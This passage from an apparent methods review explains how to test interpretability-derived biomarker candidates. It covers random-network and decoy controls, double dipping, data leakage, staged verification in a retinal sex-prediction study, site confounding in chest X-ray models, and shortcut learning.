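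*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to all explanations of networks. The title refers to an experiment from 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found responses in its brain because it didn't correct for the number of places tested. The paper recommends testing each explanation against an explicit alternative, such as the same network with random weights. With B random networks,

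p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) ÷ (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048.

In one demonstration, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the internal activity of BERT, a language model. They did much better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than classifiers using 100 randomised copies of BERT. The words in a review reveal much of its sentiment, and random layers presumably preserve some of that information. When classifiers used another language model to predict a place's location from its name, the final trained layers clearly beat random ones, so the control doesn't reject every result.

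A control with random weights tests whether training mattered, and one with shuffled labels tests whether the link between inputs and outcomes mattered. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* uses a third control to test claims that a model's scores agree with known gene regulation. It measures how well the scores agree with the known network and with 999 rewired versions of it, in which each gene keeps its number of connections but gets different partners, and compares the results.

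A candidate that fails the untrained-network control can still be a real marker. Albumin, for example, does mark liver tissue, even though an untrained network also ranks it highly. The failure means that the find can't be credited to the model's training, since a table of average gene activity would have led to the same gene. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements, and a search for candidates is exploratory. But the exemption ends when researchers cite a match with the literature as evidence that the model has learned real biology.

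### Random genes as decoys

The simplest decoy for a gene list is a random list of the same length. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet et al., 2011) compared each of 47 published signatures (gene lists whose combined activity relates to patients' survival) with 1,000 random ones. Of the 47, 42 were associated with survival, but 11 had a weaker association than the median random signature, and only 18 had a stronger association than 95% of the random ones.

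*Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks* reports that researchers tried gene signatures from unrelated studies, including one for laughter after meals and one for social defeat in mice. It also reports that random signatures are associated with proliferation genes, whose activity rises when cells divide quickly. Fast-dividing tumours tend to be more dangerous, so almost any large set of genes contains some information about survival.

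*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* defends the published signatures. It points out that a biological signature predicts a direction, such as worse survival with higher activity, while the unrelated signatures could count as predictive in either direction. Venet and colleagues had also tested the unrelated signatures on only one group of patients, and a real signature should work in several. Some random signatures meet even that requirement. In *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, researchers generated over 5 million random signatures and found 1,138 that were significant in three separate groups, although none of these were significant in a fourth.

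Comparison with decoys can greatly change how strong a result looks. *RegNetAgents* (2026) describes software that proposes genes connected to known cancer genes, and tests whether the proposals include more known cancer drivers than expected. For one set of breast cancer proposals, the odds ratio was 4.92. When the software started from random genes as decoys, the odds ratio was already 3.34 to 3.48, and the difference was of borderline significance. Proposals based only on a second gene network were no better than those for random genes.

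The same caution applies to evidence from experiments. *An Explainable and Scalable Hierarchical Tensor Framework for Integrating Multi-Omics* (2026) argues that its model's top genes are not arbitrary artefacts, partly because many are essential to cancer cells in gene-editing experiments. Some genes are essential to nearly every cell, so the share of essential genes is more informative when compared with the share among random genes that are equally active. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) includes a control of this kind for a network that grades prostate cancer. Removing the named features for either of two growth patterns eliminated most of the network's calls for that pattern. Removing any of 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched for size and activity, had a much smaller effect.

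### Experts can explain almost any list

Many genes have several known functions, and cancer researchers have studied a large share of them, so an expert who expects a list of genes to make sense can usually find a connection. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports an expectation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, compare looking through a network's visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in an inkblot. They point out that gradient-based heat maps emphasise edges, which already draw people's eyes, so the maps look right whether or not they describe the network.

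There seems to be no published experiment in which biologists interpret real and random gene lists without knowing which is which. Leavitt and Morcos review the nearest evidence, two experiments on whether heat maps help people predict a network's answers. The maps made no difference in one and helped only weakly in the other. People can apparently find a map convincing without learning much from it about what the network will do.

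Good predictions don't prove that an expert has chosen the right genes. In *The Cure* (2014), players of an online game picked genes they thought would predict breast cancer survival. The genes that experts picked predicted it about as well as commercial gene signatures did. But many randomly chosen sets of genes are also associated with survival, so this comparison can't show how much the experts' knowledge contributed.

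How much a plausible explanation is worth depends on how often false candidates get one:

new odds = old odds × (share of real candidates with an explanation ÷ share of false candidates with an explanation)

If 14% of the positives are real, and experts find a mechanism for 90% of the real ones and 80% of the false ones, then having a mechanism raises a candidate's probability of being real from 14% to only 15%. If the experts were more selective and found mechanisms for 60% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones, the probability would rise to 49%. Researchers can't estimate how often experts find mechanisms for false candidates without showing the experts some decoys.

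A team could check a model's gene list against expert knowledge by mixing it with 19 decoy lists. The decoys should be the same length as the real list, and their genes should be equally active and equally well studied, since experts would otherwise recognise the real list by its well-known genes. Experts who haven't seen the model's results then rank all 20 lists by how well they fit the disease. If they can't tell the difference, the real list has a 5% chance of coming first. Poplin and colleagues used a similar precaution when they didn't tell their eye doctors which outcome each retinal heat map was for. Heat maps from untrained networks would have made good decoys in that study.

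As another remedy, Modhukur, Patel and Lingasamy (2026), in *Beyond XAI*, ask researchers to name in advance the observation that could best refute their interpretation. They also grade the evidence behind published claims, including one study's description of the gene NR5A1 as a "candidate biomarker and druggable target" in ovarian cancer. They consider both labels too strong. Apart from the model's scores, the evidence that NR5A1 was a marker came from ten tumours, in which the study's researchers tested 18 genes without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the 18 mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 60% chance that at least one passed at the 5% level.

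### Candidates that no theory predicts

Requiring every candidate to have a known mechanism would reject the discoveries that make the search worthwhile, such as the heavy faces in the study of jailing decisions, which hardly any practitioner had thought of. Plausible ideas can also fail, as the idea of a mosaic of X chromosomes did for the retina.

Given these base rates, it seems better to require stronger evidence for implausible candidates than to reject them. In the 20% case, 80% of the positives were real with a false positive rate of 5%. In the 1% case, reaching the same share takes a rate of 0.2%. A standard two-sided test then needs about twice as many patients to keep its power at 80%. Adding that many patients is expensive, but often possible for a few promising candidates.

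Stricter limits protect only against chance. Given enough tubes, the potassium in the ones that stood overnight would pass any limit. A literature search would still help, because potassium is well known to leak from blood cells. Researchers should therefore search for known measurement errors as well as known mechanisms. Searching for measurement errors doesn't put new biology at a disadvantage.

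### Testing whether a candidate is new

A candidate may have a new name and still repeat something that doctors already measure. Suppose that proliferation has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and 0.7 with a new gene signature. The signature will then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 with the outcome even if it has no information of its own. For a linear model, the additional share of variation that a candidate explains is

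added R² = (r_c − r_k × r_ck)² ÷ (1 − r_ck²)

where r_c is the candidate's correlation with the outcome, r_k is the known predictor's, and r_ck is the correlation between the two. If the signature's correlation with the outcome is 0.5, it explains 25% of the variation alone, but it adds only 1.3 percentage points to the 36% that proliferation explains.

Researchers fit one model with the known predictors and another with the candidate added, using the same patients and the same training-test split. They compare the two models on the test data. In the retinal study, such a comparison showed no gain over the SCORE risk calculator.

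Comparing names can miss candidates that duplicate known features. *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks* found 147 gene pairs related to breast cancer survival, only one of which contained a gene from the standard proliferation list. The other genes could still rise and fall with proliferation, so the analysis has to adjust for measured proliferation.

Adjusting for a known predictor can make a candidate look new when it is not, or make a real cause look irrelevant. If the known predictor is a noisy measurement, a candidate that measures the same thing will improve the prediction by averaging out some of the noise, so it is still useful. A gene that helps make tumours dangerous by speeding up cell division could add nothing to the prediction once the analyst adjusts for proliferation.

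A review of breast cancer models shows how rarely researchers make the more demanding checks. Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, examined 59 studies that trained models on at least two kinds of molecular data to predict known subtypes. They counted only what the studies explicitly reported:

| Check | Studies out of 59 |
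|---|---|
| Computed importance scores or similar explanations | 22 |
| Tested for enrichment or other biological plausibility | 25 |
| Examined selected biology in external data | 2 |
| Tested the explanations' stability, fidelity or robustness | 1 |

Most of these studies also had a circularity problem. Fifty-seven of them predicted the tumour's intrinsic subtype, typically as assigned by PAM50, a test that classifies tumours by the activity of a fixed set of genes. All 57 used gene activity as an input, and none reported leaving out the PAM50 genes or close substitutes. When such a model ranks well-known breast cancer genes at the top, it may only have recovered the definition of the outcome.

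The studies did better on added value. Thirty-nine of the 57 compared the full model with one that used only gene activity on the same patients, and 35 reported that the other molecular data improved at least one performance measure. Pilodiya and colleagues note that these gains need not be statistically significant. Only one of the 57 tested its complete model on an independent group of patients.

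## Testing candidates on data not used to find them

Data that suggested a hypothesis can't confirm it, because researchers picked the hypothesis partly for how well it fit those data. Every measured effect combines the true effect with chance, so picking the largest effects also favors those that chance inflated.

Suppose a feature truly differs between men and women by 0.3 standard deviations, and researchers measure it in 50 people of each sex. The measured difference has a standard error of about 0.2, so it must be at least 0.33 to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. About 44% of such studies would pass, and the measured difference in those studies would average 0.48. This overestimate occurs even when nobody makes a mistake, because the significance test excludes low estimates. In new samples, the measured difference would average 0.3.

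### Circular analysis

Circular analysis, also called double dipping, means using the same data to select something and to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons whose average firing rate doesn't change after a treatment. Researchers group the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. But some of these neurons were quiet only by chance and would have returned to their usual rate anyway, so the increase can appear even if the treatment does nothing.

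Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how large the distortion can be. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select the points in one brain region whose activity differed between any two conditions, and divided the scans into a training half and a test half only afterwards. A simple classifier identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

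When they selected the points without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%, which is chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%. The first analysis had therefore exaggerated the effect for object type and produced a false one for the task. Researchers searching for markers can make the same mistake if they use all their patients to shortlist features and split the data afterwards.

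The team also examined 134 brain-scanning papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them, and another 14% gave too little detail to judge. They don't think all of these papers' main claims were wrong, since some of the distortions were probably small and some claims didn't depend on the distorted results.

### Leakage

Researchers call it leakage when information about the test data gets into a model's training. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) use the word more broadly, for any spurious link between features and outcome that comes from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. By that definition, the potassium in the tubes that stood overnight is leakage too. Their eight types of leakage include selecting features on the whole dataset, having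 the same patients in the training and test data, and using a feature that gives the answer away, such as blood pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure.

Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because they cover only fields where somebody looked for it. Some of the listed reviews do give a rate. In one review of genomics, 23 of 41 papers had selected features using the training and test data together. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that organisers of modelling competitions withhold the test data, whereas most scientists have access to the whole dataset while they build the model.

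Leakage inflates measured performance most where there is little or nothing to find. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted three characteristics of young people from the connections in their brain scans. Without leakage, the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems was 0.01. It rose to 0.48 when the team used all the data to select connections before splitting it into training and test sets. For age, which the scans predict well, the correlation rose only from 0.80 to 0.83.

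Leakage also changed which connections the models relied on. Across datasets and characteristics, the typical correlation between the weights of models with leaky feature selection and those of models without leakage was only 0.39 to 0.72. An importance ranking from a leaky model can therefore point to the wrong candidates, even when leakage inflates the model's accuracy only slightly.

Medical imaging data often leaks between training and test sets because both contain images of the same patients. One brain scan provides dozens of slices, and if some are in the training data and others in the test data, a network can recognise the patient instead of the disease. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes a study in which accuracy was 94% when the researchers split the scans by slice and 66% when they split the same scans by person. According to *From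 Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), studies that use slices or patches still rarely report whether they split by person.

### Sex differences in the retina, tested in stages

Splitting the data three ways prevents both problems. Researchers train the model on one part, narrow down the hypotheses on another, and test the remaining ones on an untouched third part. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used this design to find out how a network can tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph.

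They built the network with 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, 3,146 from a public collection and 1,600 from Vancouver General Hospital. On photographs held back from training, it reached an AUROC of 0.66 for the public collection's and 0.73 for the hospital's. A second network, trained on shuffled labels, did no better than chance.

The team then looked at heat maps based on Grad-CAM, which highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and, to some extent, the centre of vision. They also used feature visualisation, in which software alters a photograph step by step to raise the network's predicted probability that it comes from a man, or from a woman. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc, while the disc faded in the "female" versions.

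The team used these pictures to derive 14 hypotheses, each with a measurement and a predicted direction. They concerned the size, brightness and edge of the optic disc, the darkness of the ring around it, the vessels in different parts of the retina, and the vessel-free zone at the centre of vision.

If all 14 hypotheses were false and the tests independent, testing each at the 5% level would produce 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 false positives on average. The chance of at least one would be

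1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51

so a single round of tests would be more likely than not to produce a "discovery". A false hypothesis passes two separate rounds with a probability of only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which reduces the expected number of false positives from 0.7 to 0.035.

The team tested the hypotheses on 100 new photographs from the hospital, the exploration set, and took nine of them to a verification set of 400 more. For the nine final tests they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the false discovery rate. It works as follows:

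1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at position k a limit of k × 0.05 ÷ m.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit. Accept that result and all those before it.

The paper reports adjusted p-values, which are the original ones multiplied by m ÷ k. To recover the originals, one multiplies by k ÷ 9. For the number of nodes, the points where vessels branch or end, this gives 0.0136 × 1 ÷ 9 = 0.0015. In the table, the effect is the difference between the male and female averages in standard deviations:

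| Feature | Effect in exploration | Effect in verification | p-value in verification | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel nodes in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.0015 | 0.0056 |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.0035 | 0.0111 |
| Darker ring around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.0078 | 0.0167 |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.020 | 0.0222 |
| More vessel area in men, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.027 | 0.0278 |
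| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.0333 |
| More vessel area in men, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | above 0.3 | 0.0389 |
| Larger vessel-free zone in women | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | above 0.3 | 0.0444 |
| More vessel area in men, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | above 0.3 | 0.0500 |

The first five features passed. The stricter Bonferroni correction would have applied the first limit, 0.0056, to every p-value, and only the nodes and branches would have passed.

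All nine effects shrank in the new photographs, and the average for the five confirmed features fell from 0.76 to 0.24. Selection explains much of this, but perhaps not all of it. The effect for branches fell by more than three standard errors, a large drop even for a selected result, so the two sets of photographs may have differed in some other way.

The confirmed differences are also small. If the measurements are normally distributed, a randomly chosen man's photograph has more nodes than a randomly chosen woman's about 58% of the time. For vessel area in the upper outer quarter, the figure is 55%.

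### Teaching the features to ophthalmologists

Delavari and colleagues then showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of retinal photographs, each pair from one man and one woman, and asked them to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, not significantly different from guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, they reached 65.9%. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved just as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%. In the earlier quiz by Dieck and colleagues, people who had learned the vessel-angle rule averaged only 54%.

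The score for picking the man from a pair is directly comparable with an AUROC, so after the training people did about as well as the network. They also did somewhat better than one would expect from the five features. If the five measurements were independent and normally distributed, with the effects in the table, the best way of combining them would give about 65% correct choices. But the nodes, the branches and the total length all describe the same vessels, so the true figure is probably closer to 60%.

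People may be better than the software at judging how prominent the vessels are. They may also have picked up other cues from the 50 practice pairs in their training, each followed by the right answer. A group given the practice pairs without the explanation of the features would have shown how much the features contributed.

### How much the verification proves

The evidence is stronger for some of the five features than for others. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which test for a difference only in the predicted direction and so give half the p-value of a two-sided test. This is legitimate because the team stated the directions beforehand. With two-sided tests, however, the dark ring would have failed in the exploration set, and only the nodes and branches would have been confirmed.

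Ten features had p-values below 0.05 in the exploration set, but the verification table has only nine. It omits vessel area around the centre of vision, which had a p-value of 0.028. If the team had included it and it had failed, the limits for ten tests would have been slightly stricter, and only the first three features in the table would have passed.

The tests also treated all 400 verification photographs as independent, although the team's preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), reports that they came from 297 patients. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found this error in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36%.

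The effect of including some patients more than once depends on how similar two photographs of the same patient are. If no patient contributed more than two, 103 patients contributed a pair. With a correlation of 0.5 within pairs, the true standard errors would be about 12% larger than assumed, and the first three features would still pass. With a correlation of 0.8, they would be 19% larger, and even the nodes and branches would narrowly miss their limits. Five patients also probably appear in both the exploration and verification sets, because the preprint lists 75 patients for exploration and 297 for verification but only 367 in total.

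All 500 photographs came from Vancouver General Hospital, which had also supplied a third of the photographs used to build the network. The verification therefore doesn't show that the differences hold for other cameras or populations. The patients were 43 years old on average, compared with 82 for the hospital's photographs in the first part of the study. This age difference makes the agreement somewhat more impressive, but it might also explain why some hypotheses failed.

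Confirming these differences doesn't show that the network uses them. The preprint says it does, since the hypotheses came only from the network. But people chose the hypotheses after looking at pictures, and they had picked the feature visualisation settings that gave the most interpretable results. The heat maps were partly based on guided backpropagation, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights, so vessels and the edge of the optic disc would probably stand out whatever the network had learned.

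None of this weakens the test of the sex differences, since the origin of a hypothesis doesn't affect a test on new data. But to learn whether the network uses the number of nodes, one would at least have to check whether its output rises with that number among photographs of the same sex. The network was also much weaker than the one from 2018, which may rely on entirely different features.

Delavari and colleagues may have missed a feature of the centre of vision. They confirmed none there, but Korot and colleagues' network was less accurate, at 69.4%, in eyes with disease in that region.

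### Later studies of the retina

In 2025 the same team trained two networks to predict sex from photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes (*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*). They used 2,967 photographs and matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of the disease. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. In healthy eyes, the highlighted areas had been similar for both sexes.

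The team suggests that women with diabetes may be at greater risk of macular oedema, and men at greater risk of the advanced form of the disease in which new vessels grow. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it, so the study covers only the first part of the 2023 design, not the exploration or verification. The heat maps don't show whether the networks responded to signs of diabetes, because healthy eyes also differ between the sexes. Researchers could test the hypothesis without a network by comparing how often the two complications occur in men and women in a new group of patients.

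A Japanese team began with 42 directly measurable properties of the retina, such as vessel angles and colours. A regression on these properties identified the sex of people over 40 with 80.4% accuracy. Women had more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the centre of vision and a greener area around the disc. The greener area roughly fits the darker ring that Delavari and colleagues found in men, because green contributes most to brightness when software converts a colour photograph to greyscale.

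*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) used the regression's output as a scale from masculine to feminine and compared it between people with and without certain conditions. The study used only the right eyes of 1,653 people, which avoids the problem of paired photographs. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had more feminine retinas, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.017. But these were two of 13 comparisons, and the study did not correct for the number of tests. In a regression that included all the conditions together, only sex was significantly related to the scale. Yamashita and colleagues warn of chance findings and call for studies in other populations.

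### Rules for the final test

Researchers should split the data by patient before doing anything else, including selecting features or filling in missing values. All of a patient's photographs, slices and visits belong in the same part. The final test has to either use one photograph per patient or account for multiple photographs from the same patient in the analysis.

A separate exploration set is not always worthwhile. In the retinal study, a true effect of 0.3 had about a 44% chance of passing exploration and a 91% chance of then passing an uncorrected test in the verification set, so its chance of passing both was 40%. If the team had tested all 14 hypotheses on all 500 photographs at once, they would have had a 75% chance of finding the effect, even with the strict Bonferroni correction. The hypotheses had already come from the pictures, so the exploration set only shortened the list.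 A separate exploration set makes more sense when there are thousands of candidates, or when each one takes a lot of time or money to measure.

The final set also has to be large enough to detect the true effect rather than the inflated one. The exploration result for nodes would have suggested that 13 people of each sex were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Given the smaller effect found in verification, 13 of each sex would have given less than a 20% chance, and the team would have needed about 140 of each to reach 80%.

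Before opening the final data, researchers should write down each hypothesis, its direction, how they will measure the feature and which test they will use. Recording the direction justifies a one-sided test, and a significant difference in the opposite direction then counts as a failure. They should also record the number of tests, so that nobody can later dispute how many the correction for multiple testing should cover.

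Researchers can use the final data as a test only once. If a candidate fails and they adjust the measurement and try again, they are using the final data for exploration. It helps if they can't see the final data early, as in modelling competitions. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside part of their arrest data for this purpose, and a team searching for signs of sudden cardiac death sealed part of its data.

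## Confounded data and tests at other sites

Testing on new samples from the same hospital protects against chance findings, but not against a fault in how the hospital collects its data. A random split of the data doesn't help either, because both halves contain the fault, as in the potassium example.

Suppose that two hospitals each scan 1,000 people. At hospital A, 36% of them have a certain disease, and at hospital B, 4% do. The scanner at A leaves a bright corner on every image, and the one at B doesn't. A model that relies only on the corner ranks everyone from A above everyone from B, which gives

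AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of the sick scanned at A − share of the healthy scanned at A)

Hospital A scanned 360 of the 400 sick people, or 90%, and 640 of the 1,600 healthy ones, or 40%. The AUROC is therefore ½ + ½ × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.75, although the corner has nothing to do with the disease.

If the analyst sets aside a random half of the images, that half will contain about 200 sick people, 180 of them from A, and about 800 healthy people, 320 of them from A. The shares are the same as before, so the AUROC on the test half is again about 0.75. More patients would only make this estimate more precise. Within either hospital the AUROC is 0.5, because all the images there have the same corner. It would also be 0.5 at a third hospital with a single scanner.

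### Pneumonia at two hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this pattern in real data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a hospital network in Indiana. The share of X-rays with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. On combined test data from Mount Sinai and NIH, ranking patients only by hospital reached an AUROC of 0.861. A network could easily learn to do this, since one that the team trained to recognise the hospital from the X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time for both Mount Sinai and NIH.

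The team then trained networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on X-rays that they had kept out of training. The table shows the AUROC:

| Training data | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

On the combined test data from Mount Sinai and NIH, the network trained on both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931, far above its score at either one. Many pairs in the combined data consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank those correctly. Anyone with data from several sites can look for such a gap by computing the AUROC within each site and comparing it with the combined AUROC.

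Training on data from both hospitals may still have been worthwhile, since that network had the highest score in Indiana, 0.815. But Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the interval around that score runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team assembled artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate the same in every group. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network did about equally well on new data from those hospitals and on data from Indiana. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network's score rose on data from the two hospitals but not on data from Indiana.

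Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), a preprint of the same study, points out that a hospital may use some scanners for intensive care patients and others for outpatients, and that the two groups have different rates of disease.

### COVID-19 X-rays and beer drinkers' knees

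In 2020, researchers built thousands of models to recognise COVID-19 in chest images. Some researchers took all their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and all their other X-rays from another. The shares in the formula above are 1 and 0 in this case, so a model can reach an AUROC of 1 by recognising the collection, without using any medical information. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington call this worst-case confounding.

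Researchers trained networks in the same way as the published studies. The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but their accuracy fell by half on X-rays from elsewhere (Allen School, 2021). The researchers also trained networks on a collection from a single region, which should have been less confounded, and saw a similar drop.

Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how the team looked for the shortcuts in hundreds of variants of the networks. Some heat maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The watermark experiments showed that heat maps can highlight such marks even when a network doesn't rely on them, so changing the images gave more convincing evidence. Swapping the written markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without it affected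 the networks' performance. The team also used generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse, and the altered images usually changed the original networks' predictions. The results depended heavily on the data and little on the network's design.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which a knee X-ray should not reveal. The dataset had more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites (Witherspoon, 2025, *Beer, beans, and medicine*). The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

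In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, an earlier study of the same collection, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified the clinical site with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed between sites, so the collection met both conditions of the two-hospital example. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that when Hill and colleagues removed differences in site or X-ray manufacturer, the networks picked up other patterns. The networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

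Part of the 0.73 AUROC may reflect a real association. Men and women differ in their knees and, on average, in how much beer they drink, so a network that recognises sex from the bones could beat chance at any hospital. The knee still wouldn't be a useful marker, because it is easier to ask for the patient's sex. The AUROC alone isn't enough to tell how much of the result came from such differences and how much from the equipment. Hill and colleagues also caution that a network's ability to learn the year doesn't prove that it uses the year to predict something else. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill says "the burden of proof just goes way up" when researchers use models to discover new patterns in medicine.

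### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A researcher who knew about the bright corner could look for it in a heat map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut in one class of each collection. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. The prediction changed to the class with the shortcut in more than 85% of cases.

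For hand X-rays with the tag, the team measured how similar four kinds of heat map were to an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity averaged 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that did not, so a highlighted tag was only weak evidence of a shortcut. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods, even for someone looking for it.

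The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network that classifies dogs, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants saw a heat map, scores for named concepts, the most influential training images, or no explanation. Among people not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for networks with a shortcut was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the networks. The only group that rejected them, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw the concept scores.

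*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. But experiments of this kind compare networks with and without the shortcut, and a researcher with a single trained model usually has no version without the shortcut to compare it to.

Later work relies more on changing the images. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), researchers covered parts of medical images and measured the networks' performance again. For chest X-rays, this gave strong evidence that networks could use irrelevant parts of the image. For glaucoma, an eye disease, performance showed no sign of a shortcut, but the paper warns that a network can focus on the right region and still use the wrong feature in it. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a model that makes realistic changes to chest X-rays so that researchers can find and correct shortcuts. With both methods,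 researchers still have to decide what to cover or change.

Some shortcuts are unrelated to scanners. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) mentions networks that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so such a network detects patients who already have a diagnosis, and this shortcut would work at almost any hospital.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

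A January 2026 study by Goodfire and the neuroscience company Prima Mente proposed detecting Alzheimer's disease from the length of DNA fragments in the blood. Dying cells release these fragments, known as cell-free DNA. Prima Mente had used its model Pleiades and blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study to build a classifier for the disease. About half had the disease, and the people with and without it were similar in age and sex.

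Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the search for the marker. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of Pleiades' last layer and used gradients to find the components that mattered for the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, but not to fragment length.

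To test the idea without Pleiades, they computed seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 measures for each of 81 people. They drew 100 random resamples of the training data, selected measures in each, and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of them. The final length classifier was a logistic regression on these 11 measures.

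The test group consisted of 25 people from OPTIMA, another Oxford project on memory and ageing. They differed from the training group in age and method of diagnosis, and possibly in how staff had collected and sequenced the samples. Goodfire built classifiers from other information in the same way and got these results:

| Information used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
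| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so the 11 measures probably contain some information about who had the disease in this group, but how much is very uncertain. An AUROC of 0.56 would be almost useless in practice, and one of 0.95 would be excellent.

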